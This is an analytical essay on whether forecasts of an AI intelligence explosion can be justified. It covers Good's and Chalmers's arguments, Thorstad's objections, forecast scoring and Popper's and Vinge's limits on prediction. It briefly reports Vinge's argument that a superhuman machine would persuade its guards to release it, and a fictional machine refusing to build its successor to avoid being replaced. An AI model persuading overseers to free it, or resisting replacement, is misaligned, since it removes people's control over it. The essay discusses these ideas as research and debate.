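# Forecasting an Intelligence Explosion: Arguments, Track Records and Standards of Evidence

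## What a forecast of an intelligence explosion claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each round of improvement speeding up the next, until they far exceed human capability. People have predicted one since the 1960s, sometimes giving a date, and others have dismissed these predictions just as confidently.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher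 David Chalmers later rebuilt this argument premise by premise. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord noted that the argument implicitly requires the process to repeat, with each new machine designing a better one.

The inference also assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. Elsewhere in the paper, Good gave his reasons for expecting one, including an argument about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. In conclusions that he described as mainly his own opinions, he judged it "more probable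 than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

### Four claims in one phrase

Somebody who announces that an intelligence explosion is coming therefore asserts at least four things:

1. Machines able to do AI research will exist.
2. Their work will feed back into AI progress strongly enough to accelerate it.
3. The acceleration will run far before it meets a limit.
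4. All this will happen by some date.

Each claim assumes the ones above it but does not follow from them, so a reasonable person can accept the claims up to any point without accepting the rest.

Someone can accept that machines will do AI research and still doubt that progress will accelerate, because improvements may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If AI doubles the research effort each time but the next improvement needs three times the effort of the last, each improvement takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress slows. Machines might also never do the research. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of unemployment, and Ord lists obstacles such as laws, company policies and limits on how much capability may rise in a month.

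One can also accept that AI will accelerate AI research but expect the acceleration to peter out. The feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, with or without humans in the loop. Ord deliberately uses the term broadly, to include cases in which people still do almost all the work, cases in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. If the first AI-designed generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next makes it 1.25 times as fast again, and the gain keeps halving, then every round speeds up the next, but research never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting speed. If each generation instead delivered the full factor of 1.5, ten of them would make research about 58 times as fast. Both cases are recursive self-improvement, but only the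 one with the constant factor looks like the start of an explosion. Ord's examples of AI already finding better training algorithms and helping to write the code of new AI systems show that the loop exists in his broad sense, but not which case we are in. To determine that, we would also need to measure how the gains change from one round to the next.

Some mathematical models of self-improving AI contain a singularity in the mathematical sense, meaning a quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes the real quantity would get there. The modellers claim that the curve could fit well for some time before a limit bends it, and that capability might grow by many orders of magnitude in that time. Sceptics and believers therefore have to argue about how far away the limit is, which the objection that nothing grows forever does not address.

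Futurists also use "singularity" loosely, for any radical break in the history of technology, and people confuse the two senses. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, but also described the change as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve stays finite at every date, so he can only have meant the loose sense. It is hard to say what observation would prove that claim wrong.

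The term "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2012) required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Steady improvement over two centuries would meet that definition, even if no round of improvement were faster than the one before. Two people can therefore assign the same probability to "an intelligence explosion" while expecting quite different events.

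Good's date was wrong, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. His inference from such a machine to an explosion did not depend on the date, so the miss does not affect it. But the miss is evidence against whatever view of the problem's difficulty led him to expect success by 2000. A person who keeps moving the date while keeping the same confidence in everything else is not learning from the failed forecasts.

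Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole forecast is the product of their conditional probabilities. For illustration, a forecaster might give 80% to the arrival of machines that can do AI research, 60% to acceleration if they arrive, 50% to a long run if progress accelerates, and 50% to all of it happening by 2040 if it happens at all. No single figure is below 50%, but the product is 12%. This calculation is easy to misuse. The 50% for a long run must be estimated for a world where AI has already accelerated its own progress, and a long run may well look more likely in that world than it does today. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway, and the same applies here. A demonstration that AI can run experiments is relevant to whether machines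 can do AI research, but provides little evidence about how far progress can go before it reaches a limit.

### Forecasts, scenarios and speculation

People make these claims in several forms, and the form determines what would count as being wrong.

A forecast is a claim about the future with a checkable outcome, a time frame and a stated probability. A forecaster might say, for example, that there is a 20% chance that an outside auditor will confirm, before the end of 2030, that AI systems did all the research behind some company's newest model. On 1 January 2031, anyone could check whether an auditor had confirmed this.

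A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met: "If an auditor confirms this by 2030, there is a 40% chance that AI capability, on an index named in advance, will rise as much in the following year as in the previous five." If no auditor ever confirms it, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Climate projections are similar. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, in *Climate Projection*, defines one as the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, resting on assumptions about society and technology that may never come true. Much of the argument about intelligence explosions is also conditional, and readers who overlook the "if" will get the wrong probability. Someone who accepts both forecasts above, 20% for the condition and 40% for the rise if the condition is met, should put only 8% on both happening.

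A scenario is a described course of events meant to show how something could happen: "In 2029 a company sets ten thousand copies of its best research system to work on a successor, and by autumn its own staff can no longer follow the results." Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, combined the common parts of existing definitions from the literature on scenario planning. On the resulting definition, a scenario is a story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and should be possible and plausible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) distinguishes scenarios, which are alternative pictures of the future with no likelihoods attached, from forecasts, which indicate the outcomes considered most likely. Under the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". Likewise, a story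 about AI is a forecast only where its author adds probabilities or claims that others can score.

Speculation is a claim about what might happen, offered with no probability and no test that could count against it. For example, "Later machines may work on principles that no human being could understand" is speculation. The word need not be an insult. Good called his own paper speculative and declined to apologise, because he thought the early stages of any endeavour need speculation most. Speculation becomes a problem when a reader or the author treats it as though it came with a probability.

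Good's paper contains more than one of these forms. The claim that the machine would lead to an explosion is conditional and has no time frame, and "unquestionably" amounts to a probability of 100%. The sentence about the twentieth century is close to a proper forecast, with a deadline and an outcome one could more or less recognise, but "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 95%.

### How to score a probability

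Much of the vocabulary for judging probabilities comes from weather forecasting, where outcomes can be checked daily. Brier (1950), of the United States Weather Bureau, used ten forecasts of rain as an example in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the base rate was 30%. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, or how often predictions of a given kind have come true. The reference class is the group of past cases used to calculate it. For rain, the class might be all days, all January days, or all January days with a falling barometer, and each will give a different base rate. An intelligence explosion has no past cases to count, so the choice of reference class is disputed.

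Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

His score puts a single number on a set of forecasts. For each event, take the probability the forecaster stated, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the events. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and complete certainty about the wrong outcome every time scores 1. (Brier's original scale ran to 2, because he counted "rain" and "no rain" separately.)

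Suppose a forecaster says 90% for each of ten events and six of them occur. The six hits contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each, or 0.06 in all, and the four misses contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, or 3.24. The total is 3.30, for an average of 0.33. A forecaster who said 60% for the same ten events gets 0.16 for each hit and 0.36 for each miss, which averages 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the score of the forecaster who said 90%.

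The general formula shows why. If a forecaster states the same probability q every time and a fraction f of the events occur, the score is

f(1 − f) + (q − f)²

The term f(1 − f) depends only on the events. The term (q − f)² is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when q equals f. If f is 0.6, the first term is 0.24, and a forecast of 90% adds 0.3² = 0.09. By the same algebra, a forecaster who believes the chance is f gets the best expected score by saying f. Brier wanted this property because he worried about forecasters who would game the scoring system instead of studying the weather.

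Confidence improves a forecaster's Brier score if they can tell when the event is more likely. The forecaster in Brier's ten-occasion example gave high probabilities of rain on some days and low ones on others, and was mostly right. The result was a score of about 0.10 on the modern scale, where lower is better. Repeating the 30% base rate every time would have scored 0.21. Brier wrote that a forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart, but still writes down only zeros and ones, is "fooling nobody but himself".

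All of this requires repeated forecasts, however. If 90% really was the right probability for each of ten independent events, six or fewer would occur only about once in eighty such runs, so the result above is strong evidence of overconfidence. With only one event, the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and no probability in between can match it. If a 90% forecast fails, it may have been a bad forecast, or a good one where the one-in-ten outcome occurred, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. The outcome still provides some evidence. If an intelligence explosion does occur, that will favour a forecaster who said 90% over one who said 10% by nine to one. But it will provide almost no evidence about whether 90% was a better forecast than 70%, and by then the forecast will no longer be useful.

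A single case can refute a forecast of an intelligence explosion only if the forecast is certain. Good's "unquestionably" would be wrong if one ultraintelligent machine designed its successors and no explosion followed. One explosion would refute a sceptic's "never", which could never be confirmed, however much time passed. Any probability between those extremes has to be judged by the reasoning behind it or by the record of similar predictions. How have people who confidently predicted an intelligence explosion justified their confidence? How often do predictions of this kind come true? What would a forecast of an unprecedented event need before anyone could defend it?

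## The argument from principle and its growth assumption

Good was certain that an explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine. He had no data on how fast machines improve, so he reasoned from what such a machine would be able to do. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the fullest version of this argument from principle and numbered the premises so that an opponent would have to say which one fails.

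### Three premises and a qualification

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

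The conclusion is that AI++ will exist. Each line of the argument has a time limit and the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He considered these estimates conservative.

Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise, that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers replied that behaviour is enough for his purposes, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

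Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a more awkward problem for the evolutionary argument in a commentary on the paper. Intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live where it did, so our existence is weak evidence that producing intelligence is easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers was sympathetic enough to this worry to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

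The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers's example is that better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because even a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. To reject the premise, someone would have to believe that humans are at or near the peak of possible intelligence, or that our ability to build minds happens to stop at our own level. Neither seems likely, and the premise requires only that AI become slightly more intelligent than humans.

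The third premise requires a much larger increase in intelligence, and Chalmers argued for it by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that every system in the series can build a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Then AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and after enough steps the series reaches AI++. This argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other could design.

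Chalmers qualifies the argument with the phrase "absent defeaters", and his published paper defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci read the phrase more broadly in an essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank. He took it to mean absent anything that may get in the way, which would make the argument empty. Under Chalmers's definition, defeaters include a war that destroys the chip factories, a ban, and a machine that is not motivated to create a successor. A failure of the proportionality thesis is not a defeater, because the systems would then lack the capacity itself. Chalmers admitted that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, could be classified either way.

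The qualification makes the conclusion easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. If governments banned the research and AI++ never appeared, Chalmers's conclusion would not be refuted. A forecaster would also have to estimate the probability that no defeater occurs. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or a contrary motivation, in people or in machines, but he did not estimate its probability.

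### How large the gains have to be

If each system is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence reaches 2.6 times its starting level after 10 steps and nearly 11 times after 25. At step 49 it passes 100 times, the multiple Chalmers used as an example of superintelligence, and it keeps growing without bound.

Now suppose each gain is half the previous one, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Chalmers himself gave this sequence as a way for the thesis to fail. Each machine still designs a better machine, as Good described, but the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches 1.214, so the total gain stays below 22% however many generations there are.

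Halving the gain each time is a severe case. The table shows where the series ends up if the first gain is 10% and every later gain is a fixed percentage of the one before it.

| Each gain as a percentage of the previous gain | Final level (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.65 |
| 95% | 7.0 |
| 99% | about 17,300 |
| 100% | no limit |

At 95% the series levels off at seven times the starting level. At 99% it passes 100 at step 65, only 16 steps later than with constant gains. Returns can therefore diminish at every step and still produce AI++, so showing that they diminish does not refute the third premise. Defending the premise is equally hard, because nobody can tell 95% from 99% by thinking about the nature of intelligence.

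Chalmers pointed out that his argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold for only one class of systems, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every increase is at least δ. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether real systems would form such a series. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for an explosion might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

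He also passed on a parody that a teacher in the audience suggested to him at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". But a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limited capacity of brains would shrink the gains. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody must explain how designing machines differs from teaching in a way that keeps the gains large.

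The induction also leaves out time. If each generation took two years, the 49 steps to a hundredfold increase would take 98 years. Chalmers therefore discussed a second idea, the speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. If each generation also thinks twice as fast as the last, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. As Chalmers said, the laws of physics rule out the infinite version. Ord has since shown that if the time between generations stays fixed, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, no matter how quickly the improvements grow.

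Even the 10% depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He also showed that the argument can be made without referring to intelligence. It then needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Both explode if the second rises with the first; otherwise, the machines become extraordinarily good at writing programs but not much better at anything else.

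### Why digital minds might improve quickly

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, gave more concrete grounds for expecting rapid gains by listing advantages a digital mind would have over a biological one. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 75 metres per second, while software can move to faster hardware whenever someone builds it. A computer can fill a warehouse because its size isn't limited by a skull. Raising and educating a human expert takes decades, whereas anyone with spare hardware can copy a program. Programmers can change one part of a digital mind and test the result, which surgeons can't do with a person. Copies can also share the same goals, which would spare them some of the friction in human organisations.

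The strongest form of this argument barely needs the proportionality thesis. If a system is only as good at AI research as one competent human, an owner who runs 10,000 copies at ten times human speed has the labour of 100,000 researchers. When one copy finds an improvement, all of them can adopt it. Muehlhauser and Salamon added that if the software proves harder to develop than the hardware, cheap computing power will have accumulated by the time the software works, so there could be many copies from the start. Chalmers used a similar fallback, arguing that a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be many levels beyond us, even if its algorithms could not be improved further.

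These advantages are good reasons to expect AI research to speed up once machines can do it, but weaker reasons to expect the acceleration to go far. A hundred thousand researchers do not make progress 100,000 times as fast as one, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. Copying also gives only a single boost, whose size depends on the available hardware. An explosion requires the improvements from that boost to produce another at least nearly as large, so the size of the gains matters again.

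### Thorstad's objections and the answers to them

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenged that condition. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level. But he denied that anyone has given good grounds for expecting growth to accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A burst of fast growth would not be enough. Thorstad recalled a 1960 model in which the human population grew hyperbolically and became infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

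One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips also became less productive. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a trend known as Moore's law, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argued that replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

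Defenders can accept all these figures. Falling productivity slows progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate, and for chips it did. An 18-fold rise in effort over about 21 doublings means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would have roughly doubled the workforce, far more than the next doubling required. Thorstad acknowledged in a footnote that diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed research input yields and does not limit how much input machines could supply. His objection therefore shows that an explosion requires research input to grow faster than difficulty, but not that this is impossible. The chip example favors defenders, though, because improving chips also takes factories and laboratory work, which extra programs would not speed up in proportion.

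Thorstad developed that last point as an objection about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories all take time to build. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, explored a related limit in a simulation of agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish with slow tests, compared with 9.4 when tests were 100 times as fast, though the problems in the two settings also differed somewhat. Luuk built the fixed testing time into the model, so the simulation shows what such a bottleneck would do but isn't evidence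 of how severe it is in AI research. He also accepted that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, where trial and error is fast.

AI research is mostly digital, but training a large model occupies scarce chips for a long time. Such a bottleneck limits how much research can speed up, though the limit could be high. At ten times the current pace, a decade of AI progress would take a year, which would fall short of Good's explosion but still alarm most people.

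Physical limits are less disputed, because both sides accept that they exist. Thorstad noted that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers considered it unlikely that evolution had recently arrived near the upper bound of possible intelligence. Both can be right, because algorithms might keep improving after one way of making chips faster ends, and progress toward a distant upper bound could be fast or slow.

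Thorstad's best point is that growth in hardware does not show that intelligence has grown at the same rate. The number of transistors in leading circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and few people would say that the intelligence of computers grew that much. He cited work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

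The finding about games is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on the rating scale. Chess and Go players receive Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Each 400-point gain therefore multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating could also be called exponential growth. Chalmers had conceded this rescaling problem. Neither description measures how much better the program would be at designing its successor.

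But the distinction between hardware and intelligence seriously weakens the forecast in *Superintelligence* (2014), where Nick Bostrom argued that a takeoff lasting years or less was highly likely. Bostrom calculated the speed of progress by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. In one model, he let recalcitrance fall as intelligence rose, so intelligence doubled in 7.5 months, grew a thousandfold in 17.9 months and became infinite at 18. To motivate the falling recalcitrance, he supposed, roughly in line with Moore's law, that a system's capacity had been doubling every 18 months under constant effort. Thorstad replied that it was hardware capacity that had been doubling, and that the effort behind it had grown 18-fold. The rating scale does not help Bostrom here, because his assumption about effort is wrong on any scale.

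Thorstad was equally effective against Chalmers's positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad answered that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it can't show what would happen over many rounds of self-improvement. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

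### The burden of proof

So the published defences do not establish the growth assumption. Thorstad wanted a stronger conclusion, that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". He relied on the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he defined an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior, the probability assigned before looking at the specific evidence. If the arguments for an explosion fail, a reader should return to that prior. But Thorstad did not derive a figure for it, and someone who began at 20% has no reason to end up near zero just because Chalmers's example about Turing was poor. Thorstad has also softened his wording about the growth assumptions, from "implausible" in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) to "undersupported" in the abstract of the published article.

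El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tried to give direct evidence against the hypothesis. He reported that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, even if the systems were improving faster than ever. El Louadi also observed that by November 2025 no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement without human help. This is evidence that an explosion had not begun, but it has little bearing on what would happen once machines could do the research alone.

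Recent defenders have mostly responded by claiming less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defends accelerating improvement as a possibility to plan for and describes the evidence on returns to software research as mixed. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but maintains that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. Thorstad's argument has much less force against this position, since he aimed it at growth over many orders of magnitude. The position also needs less support, because people can sensibly prepare for things they don't expect. Chalmers thought that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify at least a hundred people thinking hard about it.

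An argument from principle can establish that an explosion is possible, and that it depends on how quickly the gains shrink, how long each generation takes and whether anyone stops the process. It contains no figures for these, so it yields neither a probability nor a date. The dates that Chalmers collected from advocates show how little the argument constrains their forecasts. Besides Good's missed deadline, they include the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky extrapolated his date from hardware trends and later disowned it. Chalmers himself thought human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not, but this was a personal judgement that he did not derive from his premises.

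## Whether future inventions can be predicted at all

The dates that Vinge and Yudkowsky gave rest on the assumption that people can predict when someone will invent a machine that nobody yet knows how to build. Some philosophers hold that such predictions are logically impossible. If they are right, the forecast of an intelligence explosion fails regardless of the evidence.

### Popper's argument and the invention of the wheel

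Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against thinkers who claimed to know the laws by which history unfolds, Marxists above all. In a preface that naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes, he announced that he had refuted them "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the refutation has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
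2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would deny the first step, so the argument depends on the second. Popper defended it by arguing that we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. He thought that no predictor, not even a calculating machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods.

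The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. One of two people discussing the future in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody can invent it in the future. MacIntyre had lectured on unpredictability in human affairs in 1972. SysCoI's *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021), a post on a site about systems thinking, summarises his thesis as the claim that social prediction cannot work the way physical prediction does.

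But the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, "Within ten years, somebody will find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four." This describes what the invention will do but not how it works, so the forecaster could make the prediction without inventing anything, and anyone could check it ten years later. Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that people will reach some level of performance by means nobody can yet describe.

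With computer chips, it was possible to predict a trend without knowing the inventions that would sustain it. Someone who predicted in 1971 that transistor counts would follow Moore's law would have been right for four decades, even though they could not have described the chips of 2014.

Popper could have answered that the growth in chip density is a trend rather than a law, and he warned that a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) also points out that the computer industry used Moore's law as a roadmap, so the prediction partly fulfilled itself. Companies knew what density their competitors were aiming for and when, and they spent whatever it took to keep up. This makes the prediction's success less impressive as foresight, though a forecaster who expected the industry to behave this way would still have been right.

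Popper also left room for conditional predictions. Mises Wire, an online magazine, reports an objection to his treatment of Marx, that Marx described tendencies and never predicted a fixed course of events. A forecaster of an intelligence explosion could also claim to be describing a tendency, but a tendency with no date or stated condition can't be scored.

### What makes a subject predictable

Like the better Stone Age prediction, Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine described what it could do and said nothing about its design. Vinge did the same in 1983, when he said that the process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted and that this was not important. So the logical form of Popper's argument does not rule out the first of the forecast's four claims, that machines able to do AI research will exist. This does not settle whether anyone has grounds for believing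 that claim or for putting a date on it.

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher set out three conditions for rational prediction in *Predicting the Future* (1998). Forecasters need data about the past and present, the data must show a pattern, and the pattern must last into the period they are predicting. Eclipses meet all three conditions, so they can be predicted centuries ahead. Rescher also described a trade-off between detail and security, in which more detailed forecasts are more likely to be wrong. "AI systems will do more of the work of AI research in ten years than they do now" is much safer but much less useful than "a company will automate its last research job in March 2031".

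AI research has plenty of data and some clear patterns, but the last condition is the weak one. Economists can measure how much effort discoveries take on average, even though no one can describe the ideas that haven't been discovered. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites work by Bloom and colleagues in which research productivity halves about every 13 years across several sectors. A forecaster could have used this regularity to estimate how much effort future discoveries would take without knowing what any of them would be, much as an insurer estimates next year's deaths without knowing who will die.

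However, Bloom and colleagues measured research done by people, and an intelligence explosion would begin when machines took over that work. The pattern should continue if the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, as Thorstad argued, but it could end if much of the difficulty comes from human limits, such as the years each new researcher needs to learn what is already known. The data can't settle this because they cover no period in which machines did the research.

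The distinction between content and performance therefore gives less support to the claims about acceleration and how far it will go. Those claims depend on how much each undiscovered improvement will help and how much research effort it will take to find, which are facts about the content of the discoveries. A forecaster can estimate them from past averages, but must then assume that the averages hold in conditions unlike any in the record. Even the first claim has this problem if automating AI research requires a concept that today's methods lack, because the date of automation then depends on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

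Popper's argument counts equally against confident scepticism. Someone who says that no machine will match human researchers this century is also predicting the growth of knowledge, since the claim implies that nobody will find the ideas needed to build one.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, held that the direction of technology is predictable even if the course of science is not, because known physics already shows what kinds of machine could exist. This reasoning may show what could be built, but not when. Nordmann complained that such forecasts confuse what the laws of nature permit with what people can build. Drexler's own dates support the complaint. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he came last among seven futurists who made thirty-year predictions in 1995. Forecasts of AI have the same problem. The brain shows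 that physics permits human-level intelligence, but the fact that it evolved doesn't show whether engineers need ten more years or two hundred to match it.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Even if a forecaster could date the arrival of superhuman intelligence, it would be unclear how much anyone could say about what comes next. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) made a precise claim about the arrival but said that our models would not work beyond it.

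Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, relying largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so that his deadline could not keep moving. He left open how it would happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

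He called the event "the Singularity", in the loose sense of a radical break, and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had met the problem first. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall" within decades.

Someone can predict when an event will happen without knowing its consequences. Anyone can give the date of the next American presidential election, for example, without knowing what the winner will do. But forecasts of an intelligence explosion are about how fast progress goes after machines surpass people, which is mostly beyond the point where Vinge thought prediction fails. Vinge made such a forecast himself. He expected "an exponential runaway", reasoning that humans solve problems faster than natural selection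 because they can simulate the world in their heads, and that superhuman minds would run such simulations faster still. If all our models must be discarded at the Singularity, his model of the runaway must be discarded too, along with any model in which the machines turn out harmless or progress slows down.

Vinge did not really hold the strict version, since he makes predictions in the same essay based on familiar ideas about persuasion and competition. He argues that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its guards would find a way to persuade them to release it. He also argues that legal bans would fail because automation gives competitors too great an advantage.

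He put the claim more cautiously when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it on an email list, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hal Finney questioned the popular comparison behind this claim, that we would understand posthuman minds no better than insects understand us. Butterflies know nothing of human society, but they avoid large animals, and this works well enough with people. Lice and cockroaches thrive among humans. Finney concluded that we might predict simple things about far more capable beings without following their thoughts.

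The economist Robin Hanson tried to focus the debate on Vinge's exact claim, but decided that there wasn't one beyond "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He also doubted that growth would be as fast as Vinge seemed to have in mind. He estimated that if total computing power set the pace of growth and kept growing at its rate at the time, growth would have a doubling time of about two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

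Finney's point seems right to me, but it doesn't address the hard part of the forecast. General constraints, such as the need for energy, will probably apply to future machines. But the size of the gain from each round of self-improvement is the kind of detail that a butterfly's model leaves out.

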